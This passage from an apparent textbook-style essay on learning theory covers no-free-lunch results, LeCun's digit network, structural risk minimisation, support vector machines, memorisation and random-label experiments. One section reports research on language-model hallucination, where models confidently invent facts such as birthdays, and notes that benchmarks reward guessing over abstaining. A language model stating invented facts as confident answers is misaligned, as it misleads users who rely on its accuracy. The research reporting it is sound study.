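Every prediction is wrong about one of the two untried kinds on average, the same as a coin toss. Each untried kind is tasty in half of the labellings, so any prediction about it is wrong in half of them. The result doesn't depend on the six bowls she has tried or on how she arrived at her prediction. The same holds for any number of features and any sample that leaves some kinds untried.

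Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a standard method, the learner sets aside some of her examples and keeps the rule that does best on them. According to Wolpert, she has no more formal justification for this than for keeping the rule that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the calculation but object to the average, which gives all four labellings equal weight. That amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides the taste of each untried kind. Nobody could then learn anything about the untried kinds from the first six bowls, so it is unsurprising that no learning method has an advantage. Wolpert answered that anyone who believes in another weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified his own, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over all the ways the world might be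 is supposed to describe.

A weaker result holds without the average. Any method that works from the data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. The adversary who tossed a coin for each kind of papaya gave one such result. So every such method has a built-in preference for some situations over others, and no preference suits every situation. Machine learning researchers call this preference the method's inductive bias.

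Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that most standard methods do not work from the data alone. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error, for example, requires both data and a function class. Given any class of finite VC dimension and enough examples, this method will probably find a rule close to the best in the class. Choosing the rule with the *highest* training error has no such guarantee for any class worth using. We can therefore say that the first method is better without claiming anything about how the world is arranged. Prior knowledge enters through the choice of class, which is made for each problem and is not part of the method.

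The justification is therefore relative to the class. If the engineer supplies only bad rules, the method will reliably find the least bad one.

### Building knowledge of strokes into a network

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes how LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tried to build such knowledge into a machine that read zip codes for the US Postal Service. They trained it on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. Both sets contained digits that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

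Their machine was a *neural network*, a rule made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and its own offset, and passes the total through a fixed S-shaped curve. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. The layout of the units determines the function class, which contains one rule for every setting of the weights and offsets. Training starts from random settings and changes them a little after each example to reduce the error.

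LeCun and colleagues knew that distinctive features, such as the end of a stroke, can appear at many places in a picture, so a detector that is useful in one place is probably useful elsewhere. They also knew that only the approximate position of a feature matters for recognising a digit. A designer who knew nothing about digits might connect every unit to every pixel.

They built this into the first two layers. The picture has 16 by 16 pixels, and each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 25 weights and an offset. The units form 12 groups of 64. The units in a group cover 64 different patches, spaced two pixels apart, but share the same 25 weights, which is called *weight sharing*. Each group therefore detects one feature everywhere in the picture, and training has to find the weights for that feature only once. The second layer treats the outputs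 of the first the same way, again in steps of two, so the network gradually discards exact positions. The last two layers have no restrictions.

| Layer | Units | Connections | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Without weight sharing, the same layout would have had 64,660 adjustable numbers, almost nine for each training digit. The unshared network can express every rule that the shared one can, with some of its weights equal, so sharing shrinks the class and cannot raise its capacity. LeCun and colleagues expected sharing to reduce the VC dimension, and with it the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

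After 23 passes through the training digits, the network misclassified 10 of them (0.14 per cent) and 102 of the test digits (5.0 per cent). A comparison network with a single layer of 40 units between the pixels and the output, each connected to every pixel, got 1.6 per cent of the training digits and 8.1 per cent of the test digits wrong. A post office would rather have a clerk read a doubtful digit than misroute a letter, so the networks were also compared on how many digits each had to refuse to be 99 per cent right on the rest. The network with shared weights had to refuse 12.1 per cent and the other 19.4 per cent.

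The shared network seems to have done better mainly because its class contained better rules, or rules that training could find more easily, and not because of low capacity, as is often claimed. The fully connected network had 10,690 parameters, only about 10 per cent more than the shared one. If the number of parameters were a good guide to capacity here, the two networks should have had about the same gap between training and test error. The gaps differed somewhat, at 6.5 percentage points for the fully connected network and 4.9 for the shared one, but the fully connected network also did worse on the digits it was trained on. This suggests that knowledge about strokes lowered the approximation error at a fixed number of parameters.

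The number of parameters may be a poor guide to the size of a class, as it was for sine waves. LeCun and colleagues gave no figure for the VC dimension of either network. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, who worked on the same kind of problem, remark that the VC dimension is quite difficult to determine analytically in most practical cases.

The class can also be too small. When LeCun and colleagues shrank it further by using fewer groups of shared units, the networks did worse.

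The bounds could not have guaranteed a low error for any of these networks. If the shared network's VC dimension was anywhere near its 9,760 parameters, the bound for 7,291 examples would be vacuous. The evidence that the network worked came from the test digits. For one rule fixed before the test, 2,007 examples give a margin of 3.6 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, so the true error is at most about 8.6 per cent. If the group had tried ten networks and reported the best, the union bound would raise the margin only to 4.4 points. Thirty-three years later Karpathy rebuilt the network in *Deep Neural Nets*, trained it on digits from a substitute collection and got a test error of 4.09 per cent.

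### Structural risk minimisation

LeCun and colleagues chose their class by judgement and by trying a few alternatives. Vladimir Vapnik, who had moved to the same laboratory, had a general procedure for choosing among several classes with the help of the data, which he called *structural risk minimisation*. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* also uses postcode recognition as its example.

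Before seeing any data, the learner arranges her classes in a sequence, H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on, in which each class contains the one before it. She also gives each class a weight w_k, and the weights may add up to at most 1. She then applies the ordinary bound to every class, but allows class H_k only the share w_k of the total risk δ of a misleading sample. For finite classes the result is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H_k| + ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_k)) / 2n).

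The probability that the bound fails for class H_k is at most w_k δ. By the union bound, the probability that it fails for at least one class is at most the sum of these, which is no more than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold at once, and the learner can choose a class after seeing the data. She picks the rule with the lowest training error plus penalty, where the penalty is the square-root term in the bound for the smallest class that contains the rule. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm.

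The traveller can do this with her four classes. Suppose she gives each a weight of one quarter and eats 2,000 papayas.

| Class | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | 26% | 6.1% | 32.1% |
| Two rectangles | 4% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Four rectangles | 3% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Any rule | 0% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

She chooses the pair of rectangles, although it gets 80 of her papayas wrong and another rule gets none wrong. Keeping four classes open widens her margin only slightly. If she had committed to pairs of rectangles from the start, the margin would have been 7.3 points instead of 7.5, and for the other classes the difference is at most 0.3 points.

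The procedure also works for infinite sequences of classes. The class of polynomial curves of every degree has an infinite VC dimension, so the ordinary theorem gives no guarantee for it. But each single degree has a finite VC dimension, so a learner can rank the degrees and penalise them. The guarantee is weaker because the number of examples she needs depends on which degree contains the best rule, which she does not know in advance.

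### Choosing the degree of a polynomial

Support vector machines, which Vapnik developed with colleagues at Bell Laboratories, apply the same idea to very large classes of functions. *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, 1996) attributes their success to the fact that they minimise a bound on the expected test error.

A support vector machine can separate digits with a polynomial in the pixel values, so its boundary can depend on products of several pixels as well as on single ones. If we treat each product as a separate measurement, the boundary is flat in the enlarged space, and the machine looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin. For a picture of 256 pixels, a polynomial of degree 4 has about 186 million coefficients, and one of degree 7 has about 16 trillion. If we measured capacity by counting coefficients, we would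 reject both, since there were only 7,291 training digits.

The margin gives a different measure, since the bound on the VC dimension of wide-margin boundaries does not depend on the number of coefficients. *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels* states the bound in terms of the boundary's weights, since a smaller weight vector means a wider margin. An engineer can therefore train a machine for each degree, measure its margin, and estimate its VC dimension.

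In 1995 Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik tested whether this estimate could pick the degree. For each degree, they trained one yes-or-no classifier per digit on the postal digits. The degree 1 classifiers, which have straight boundaries, made many training mistakes, so their test error could not be predicted from capacity alone. Training errors were small for degrees 2 to 7, and among these the average estimated VC dimension was lowest at degree 4. The degree 4 classifiers also made the fewest mistakes on the test digits, so the researchers could have chosen the best degree from the training digits alone.

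This is a limited success for the theory's ranking of classes. The agreement held for the ten yes-or-no classifiers, but it may not hold for the combined machine that names a digit. The estimate was useful for comparing one degree with the next, but it was not a proper bound and did not guarantee any particular error rate, because it used a margin measured after fitting the data.

### Simplicity without a simple world

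A learner who penalises larger classes will sometimes choose a rule from a smaller class over one that fits the data better. One worry is that this helps only if the truth lies in a small class. Similarly, the philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity stands in for particular background facts, and is a good guide only where the ordering of the classes matches those facts. A 2022 paper by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seems to confirm this worry. They compared structural risk minimisation with choosing the best-fitting rule from all the classes together. The penalty gave a better guarantee if the true rule lay in the simple class, and a worse one if it lay in the complex class.

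Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees differ in this way but argues that the learner should consider how much they differ. He takes 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule lies in the 25th class, the margin under structural risk minimisation is about half of what it would be for a learner who treated all 100 as one class. If the best rule lies only in the last class, the margin is about 2 per cent larger than that learner's. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, the penalty makes sense even if the learner has no opinion about where the best rule lies.

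That doesn't help an unlucky learner much if her guarantee was too weak to begin with. Sterkenburg's second step is to argue that she will probably find out. If the procedure selects a rule from an early class and its training error is low, the bound is tight and she has some reason to trust the rule. If its training error is high, the bound is just as tight, and she has reason to think that the class is bad. If the procedure selects a rule from far along the sequence despite the heavy penalty, that suggests her ordering suits the problem poorly. In the last two cases she should rethink the problem.

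The argument supports trading fit for simplicity as a policy, without assuming that the truth is simple. If the learner treats each rule as a class of its own, however, all the classes have the same capacity, and the penalty depends only on the weight she gave each rule. This raises the question of how much the argument concerns simplicity at all. Sterkenburg answers that the example shows only that a learner can choose her classes so that capacity makes no difference. In the usual case of nested classes with growing VC dimensions, the penalty includes their capacities whether or not she thinks about them.

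He also notes that the argument is limited because the learner chooses the nesting herself. The theorems hold for any sequence of classes fixed in advance, and they give no reason to arrange polynomials by degree rather than in some stranger order. So they support a penalty on the capacity of whichever classes the learner put later in her sequence, but not the general advice to prefer a straight line to a curve that fits equally well.

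She also cannot avoid the choice by including every possible rule, because no sequence of classes with finite VC dimension covers all the rules when there are infinitely many possible inputs. She must fix the sequence before she sees the data. Otherwise she could pick a rule that fits the data perfectly and put a class containing only that rule first.

### Shifted copies

The support vector machines that classified postal digits had no built-in information about strokes. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would have made the digits unreadable to a person but would not have changed the machines' performance, because a polynomial in the pixels does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

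Schölkopf and colleagues found a way to supply the missing knowledge with little extra computation. It works because the boundary in this method depends only on the *support vectors*, the training examples that lie closest to it or on the wrong side. If the engineer deleted all the others and trained again, she would get the same boundary. In the 1995 experiments, polynomials and two other types of classifier each used about 4 per cent of the training digits as support vectors, and these were largely the same digits.

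Burges and Schölkopf describe the resulting method in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*. They train a machine, keep only its support vectors, and make four copies of each, shifted one pixel up, down, left and right, with the same label as the original. They then train a second machine on the copies. Shifting every training digit would also work, but training would be much slower, and most of the copies would lie too far from the boundary to affect it.

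They tested this on a larger collection called MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. The error on the test digits fell from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent, but training took twice as long and classification was roughly half as fast. Changing the kernel, the formula for comparing two pictures, to a different polynomial or another function brought the error down to 0.8 per cent. The best networks with shared weights had reached 0.9 per cent, or 0.7 per cent when several were combined. So a machine that learned about shifts from extra examples came close to networks that had this knowledge built in.

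The extra examples do not count towards n in the bounds, because a shifted copy of a digit is not an independent draw from the source. They encode the engineer's knowledge that a small shift does not change the label. She also has to know which transformations do change it, since a small rotation leaves a 6 as a 6 but half a turn makes it a 9.

### Built-in symmetry and large amounts of data

Since those experiments, engineers have moved towards larger classes with fewer built-in assumptions. Sterkenburg quotes Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that deep learning relies on "rich but generic models", usually chosen without a particular theory of how the data arise. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the plain advice to keep the class small still matters much in practice.

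The table of papaya classes suggests that built-in knowledge should stop helping, given enough data, if it is only roughly true. The single rectangle, for example, leaves an approximation error that no amount of data removes, so a larger class does better with enough examples. A restriction that is exactly true adds no such error, because the best rule satisfies it. Its advantage should shrink as data accumulate but should not become a disadvantage.

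Photographs fit the first description. Networks like LeCun's assume that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature means the same thing wherever it appears. In 2020 researchers at Google compared them with the vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns from the data how they relate. It still applies the same weights to every patch, so it keeps part of these assumptions. When both were trained on about 1.3 million pictures, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate. After training on 14 million to 300 million, it matched or overtook the older networks.

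The laws of mechanics come closer to the second description, since turning a whole system of moving bodies turns all their later positions with it. In 2024 Johann Brehmer and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with ones that had this symmetry built in, testing how well they predicted the motion of colliding rigid bodies. The symmetrical networks needed less data. The ordinary ones could close that gap if they trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies, much as the support vector machines had learned from shifted digits. But this took a lot of computation, and the symmetrical networks were more accurate at every amount of computation that Brehmer and colleagues tried.

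## Names and telephone numbers: problems with no short rule

LeCun and colleagues could shrink their class because they knew something useful about pen strokes. For some problems, no such knowledge exists. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of learning to map people's names to their telephone numbers. They note that only a model of large capacity can explain all the training data, and that this capacity makes the margin in the VC bound large.

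Suppose the traveller plans to learn from 1,000 names in the island's telephone directory, and predicts only whether a person's number ends in an odd digit. A name has no bearing on the digit, so before she looks, all 2^1000 labellings of the names are equally probable. To be sure that some rule will fit, she needs a class that can produce every labelling. Such a class shatters the 1,000 names, so its VC dimension is at least 1,000.

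With h = n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is

√((1000(ln 2 + 1) + ln 80) / 1000) ≈ 1.30.

The bound allows a rule that is right about all 1,000 names to have an error rate of up to 130 per cent on new names. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is vacuous, and the perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will get the next name right.

She gains little by accepting some risk of failure. To have an even chance of fitting the 1,000 digits, her class must produce at least half of the labellings, which by Sauer and Shelah's lemma requires a VC dimension of at least 500. A one-in-a-thousand chance requires about 450. The margins are then 1.09 and 1.06, which are still vacuous because they exceed 1. The no-free-lunch calculation weights all labellings equally, which is a fair description of this directory, so no method will predict a new person's digit better than a coin toss.

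### No pattern, or an intricate one

An engineer may also need a large class for data that do follow a pattern, if the pattern is complicated. The same face looks different from the side, in shadow or ten years later, and a grammar has many constructions and exceptions. A class flexible enough to contain a good rule for recognizing faces or grammatical sentences can usually also fit many arbitrary labellings of a small sample.

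The VC bound is the same in both situations because it depends only on the training error, the VC dimension, the number of examples and δ. If the engineer's class for faces has a VC dimension of 1,000 and she has 1,000 photographs, her margin is also 1.30, even if her rule is excellent.

When she collects more photographs, her class can stay the same size, because the new ones show more of the same pattern. But to keep fitting the directory, a class has to grow as names are added, because every new name brings a new arbitrary digit.

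| Examples | Margin if the VC dimension stays at 1,000 | Margin if the VC dimension equals the number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 1.30 |

If some rule in the engineer's class still fits a million photographs, its true error is at most 9 per cent. If the traveller kept adding names while her class stayed at a VC dimension of 1,000, soon no rule in it would fit. Every rule is wrong about half of all new names, so by the same bound its training error would be at least 25 per cent on 100,000 names and 41 per cent on a million.

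A problem can have a pattern even if somebody used a large class to fit its data. The class of all rules fits any set of papayas that a rectangle fits, so the use of a large class does not show that a small one would have failed. The failure of one small class also does not show that every other small class would fail. If the telephone company issued numbers in the order in which people subscribed, for example, the names would still be useless to the traveller, but the subscription dates would let her predict the numbers almost exactly.

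There may also be a short rule that nobody can find. If the company produced each number by encrypting the subscriber's name with a secret key, a few lines of code would generate the whole directory. To anyone without the key, the digits would look random, and no practical amount of data would reveal the rule.

### How many examples a large class needs

The generalisation bounds give a number of examples that is enough for learning, while a lower bound gives a number that any learner needs. We can prove a lower bound by refining the argument about the adversary who tossed a coin for each kind of papaya.

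Suppose the class shatters d kinds of input. The adversary makes one kind very common, divides a probability of 4ε equally among the other d − 1, and tosses a coin to label each kind. A particular rare kind is still missing after n examples with probability at least 1 − 4εn/(d − 1). If n = (d − 1)/(8ε), this is at least one half, so on average the missing kinds carry a probability of at least 2ε. The learner can only guess their labels and gets half of them wrong. Her true error therefore averages at least ε, whatever method she uses. To guarantee an average error below ε on every source, for any ε up to a quarter, she needs

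n > (d − 1) / (8ε).

For a VC dimension of 1,000, that is about 1,250 examples for an error of 10 per cent and about 12,500 for an error of 1 per cent. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published a bound of this form in 1989. When some rule in the class is perfect, it closely matches the upper bound on the number of examples needed, which also grows in proportion to d and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to 1/ε.

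Each unit of VC dimension is one yes-or-no question that the class leaves open, and in the worst case a learner can answer it only from data, whatever method it uses. On an easier data source, however, a learner with a large class and few examples may still do well.

The telephone directory is close to the worst case. Suppose it has a million names, all equally common, and the traveller receives them at random with repeats. To get 90 per cent of the digits right, she has to know four fifths of the names and guess the rest, which takes about 1.6 million examples. The lower bound is 1.25 million. By then she has memorised most of the directory without finding a rule that connects names with numbers.

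### Cases that occur only once

A copy of the directory is still useful if the same names come up again. Vitaly Feldman based a theory of accurate learning on this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He wanted to explain why the best image and text classifiers fit their training examples almost perfectly, including the mislabelled ones, even though their accuracy on new examples is often only 50 to 80 per cent. On the usual view, fitting a wrong label makes the class of functions larger for no benefit.

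Feldman treats the source as a mixture of many groups. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into species, viewpoints and backgrounds. A few groups are common and a very large number are rare, a distribution known as a long tail. In a sample of n examples, many groups will appear exactly once, and the learner may be unable to work out the label of a group's only example from the other examples.

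How much remembering that label helps depends on how rare the group is. If the group makes up about 1 in n of the source, remembering the label improves accuracy on the whole group, which raises overall accuracy by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer, the gain is close to nothing. A learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so to be accurate on groups of the first kind, it has to memorise examples from the second kind as well.

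Feldman calculated how much refusing raises the error for a source with 50,000 groups, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only one from their group. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15 per cent.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example comes from a common group, the learner can correct the label from neighbouring examples and should not memorise it. If the example is the only one from its group, its label is the best evidence available, and the learner has to accept it.

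This does not justify the traveller's rule of memorising every papaya, because that rule did not use the memorised papayas to predict anything about similar ones. Feldman assumes that a learner's prediction for one member of a group affects her predictions for the rest.

The evidence he had in 2019 was indirect. Some training methods protect privacy by limiting the effect of any single example, so they cannot memorise individual labels. One group that used them reported 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent without the protection. The drop fits his theory, but these methods also add noise to training, which could account for part of it.

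Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory directly on images in 2020, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. Both studies supported it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that a learner can combine rare features it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising hurts when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets.

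### Birthdays

Birthdays resemble telephone numbers, since a person's name and career do not determine them. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, tend to invent such facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

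Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the cause is statistical and would remain even if the training text contained no errors. *Nature* published a revised version of the work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Their proof turns the writing of statements into a classification problem. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set that are false. A test draws a statement from the training source half the time and a random member of E the other half, and the task is to label it valid or false. Any language model can serve as a classifier here if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is

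error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ stands for miscalibration, not the probability of a misleading sample. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output above the threshold and the share of the training source above it.

The proof handles the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is a false statement above the threshold. Each one appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. The second is a valid statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30 per cent of the training source, and therefore 15 per cent of the test. A well-calibrated model also produces statements below the threshold 30 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because the model produces each valid one with probability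 at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer valid statements than false ones.

Training encourages calibration. If δ were not zero, the model could predict the training text better by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and adjusting the rest to match. So a model that has learned to predict text well will have a small δ, and it will make mistakes wherever valid statements are hard to tell from false ones. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so a good model makes few mistakes there. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and a model can tell which is right only if it appeared in the training text.

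For facts of this arbitrary kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. An example whose fact appears only once would have been new if it had come last. The share of such examples therefore estimates the chance that the next one will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once. Its errors come from the birthdays it never saw, which it guesses correctly about one time in 365.

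If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the simple version of the result gives a hallucination rate of at least 20 per cent. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula lowers this minimum to 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and to 8 per cent with a million. The bound cannot be improved much, because a calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most about the share of birthdays that appear only once.

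Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know", as the later work does. A model that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), also explains that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Because of the lower bound on examples, a learner cannot know arbitrary facts she has not seen, but she can decline to guess.

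They argue that models keep guessing because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer mistakes.

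Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction about facts seen once. They trained simple models, which chose each word based on the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in nearly a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The simple version of the bound predicts a steeper slope, but the full bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They also found that the numbers varied so much between models that the formula is better used as a guide than as an equation.

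The second experiment deliberately made models overconfident about part of the data. Hallucinations by a small model called T5-small fell by about 40 per cent after 5 per cent of the examples were repeated ten times near the end of training. But repetition at the end made two GPT-2 models worse, and repetition at the start reduced their hallucinations by only 8 to 10 per cent.

According to *Innovation* (2026), the general form of the 2023 theorem has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, so the bound becomes vacuous once the text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence by assuming more about how probable the individual facts are.

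Kalai and colleagues also discuss a case that their bound does not explain. Models have been notorious for inventing references, yet books and articles usually appear in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and other people's reference lists, so few of them should be facts seen once. The bound is only a lower bound, so it allows any higher error rate. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database, which would make these failures approximation errors. They explain miscounted letters in the same way. Models read text in chunks of several letters, and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave a count of two or three for the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

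Facts seen once account for only part of the problem, because models can also make errors when they have the knowledge they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it was. On 2,925 such questions, eight versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models gave the wrong name between 2.5 and 37 per cent of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues think that a common association can outweigh the detail that should decide the question. In one of their examples, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there.

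### How much a language model can store

The number of arbitrary facts a model can hold depends on its capacity, and researchers have measured that capacity by training models on data with no pattern. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, generated sequences of 64 tokens, the units in which language models process text, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. Nothing about one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them.

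They measured storage by compression. A model that has memorised a sequence gives it a high probability, so the sequence can be encoded in fewer than the 704 bits it would otherwise need. The number of bits saved is the amount stored. Adding up the savings over the whole training set gives the model's total.

Trained models of the GPT-2 design, with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, stored small data sets completely. As the data grew, the total amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 of the random sequences. Training does not always find the best setting of the parameters, so 3.6 bits is a lower bound on what the models could store per parameter.

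Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. By contrast, the sine wave's single parameter could hold any number of labels if it had enough digits.

The figure also depends on the set-up. Cover counted two labels per adjustable number for straight lines, and another group estimated about two bits per parameter for language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on its own small models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

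At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is roughly 2,000 times as much. A birthday contains about 8.5 bits, so a model would need two or three parameters to store one, and more to record whose it is.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, which has patterns. To separate stored passages from general knowledge of the language, they counted only the bits that a model saved beyond what a reference model, trained on much more text, would save. With little text, the models mostly memorised. A model's predictions of new passages got worse as the amount of text approached its capacity, and began to improve once the text exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages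 has to use the same parameters for what many passages have in common. The total stayed level for random sequences because they have nothing in common.

The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models could complete them. Models trained on a very small set completed every passage. Models trained on the largest sets still completed some, but no more often than they completed passages they had never seen.

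## Neural networks trained on random labels

Before Morris and colleagues tested language models on random tokens, researchers had run a similar, famous test on image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why neural networks predict well when they have many more parameters than training examples. They replaced the labels in a standard set of photographs with random ones and trained the same networks again. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

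### The experiment

Most of the tests used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, each showing one of ten things, such as a frog, a truck or a ship. Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, share weights across the picture as LeCun's digit reader did. The others connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, and have one or three inner layers of 512 units. The networks have between 24 and 35 parameters for each training photograph, compared with 1.3 for each digit in LeCun's network.

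For the main test, Zhang and colleagues gave every training photograph a label drawn at random from the ten classes. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "ship", and it kept that label throughout training. They kept everything else the same, including the settings of *stochastic gradient descent*, the training procedure that adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
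|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three inner layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One inner layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new photographs than guessing, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time when there are ten equally common classes. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also made no training errors, but the small Inception classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

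When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the corrupted share grew. The networks used whatever pattern remained and memorised the exceptions. In other tests, the researchers kept the true labels but shuffled the pixels of the images or replaced them with random noise. The small Inception network still reached zero training error. It began to fit pure noise sooner than it fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do.

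ImageNet is a larger collection, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network trained on random labels for these photographs matched 95.2 per cent of the labels. It classified 0.11 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single inner layer can fit any labels. Suppose there are n examples, each consisting of d numbers. Choose d weights that turn each example into a single number, different for every example, and put the examples in increasing order of that number. Now add n inner units. Unit j outputs zero until the number passes a threshold just below the j-th example's, and its output rises in proportion after that. The first example activates only the first unit, so we can choose that unit's output weight to give the first label. The second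 example activates the first two units, so we can choose the second output weight to correct for the first unit's contribution, and so on to the last example. The construction needs d weights, n thresholds and n output weights. For CIFAR10, where each cropped photograph consists of 2,352 numbers, the total is 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in any of the tested networks.

### Switching off regularisation

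Engineers often use *regularisers* in training to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without three of them. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, as Burges and Schölkopf did with shifted digits. Weight decay pushes the weights towards zero. Dropout ignores a random selection of units at each training step.

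The table above gives results with all of these turned off. Random cropping and weight decay together lowered the small Inception's test error from 14.3 to 11.0 per cent and AlexNet's from 23.9 to 18.8 per cent. Weight decay changed the test error of the two networks without shared weights by one point or less. On ImageNet, turning everything off raised the test error from 22 to 40 per cent, and data augmentation alone brought it back down to 27 per cent.

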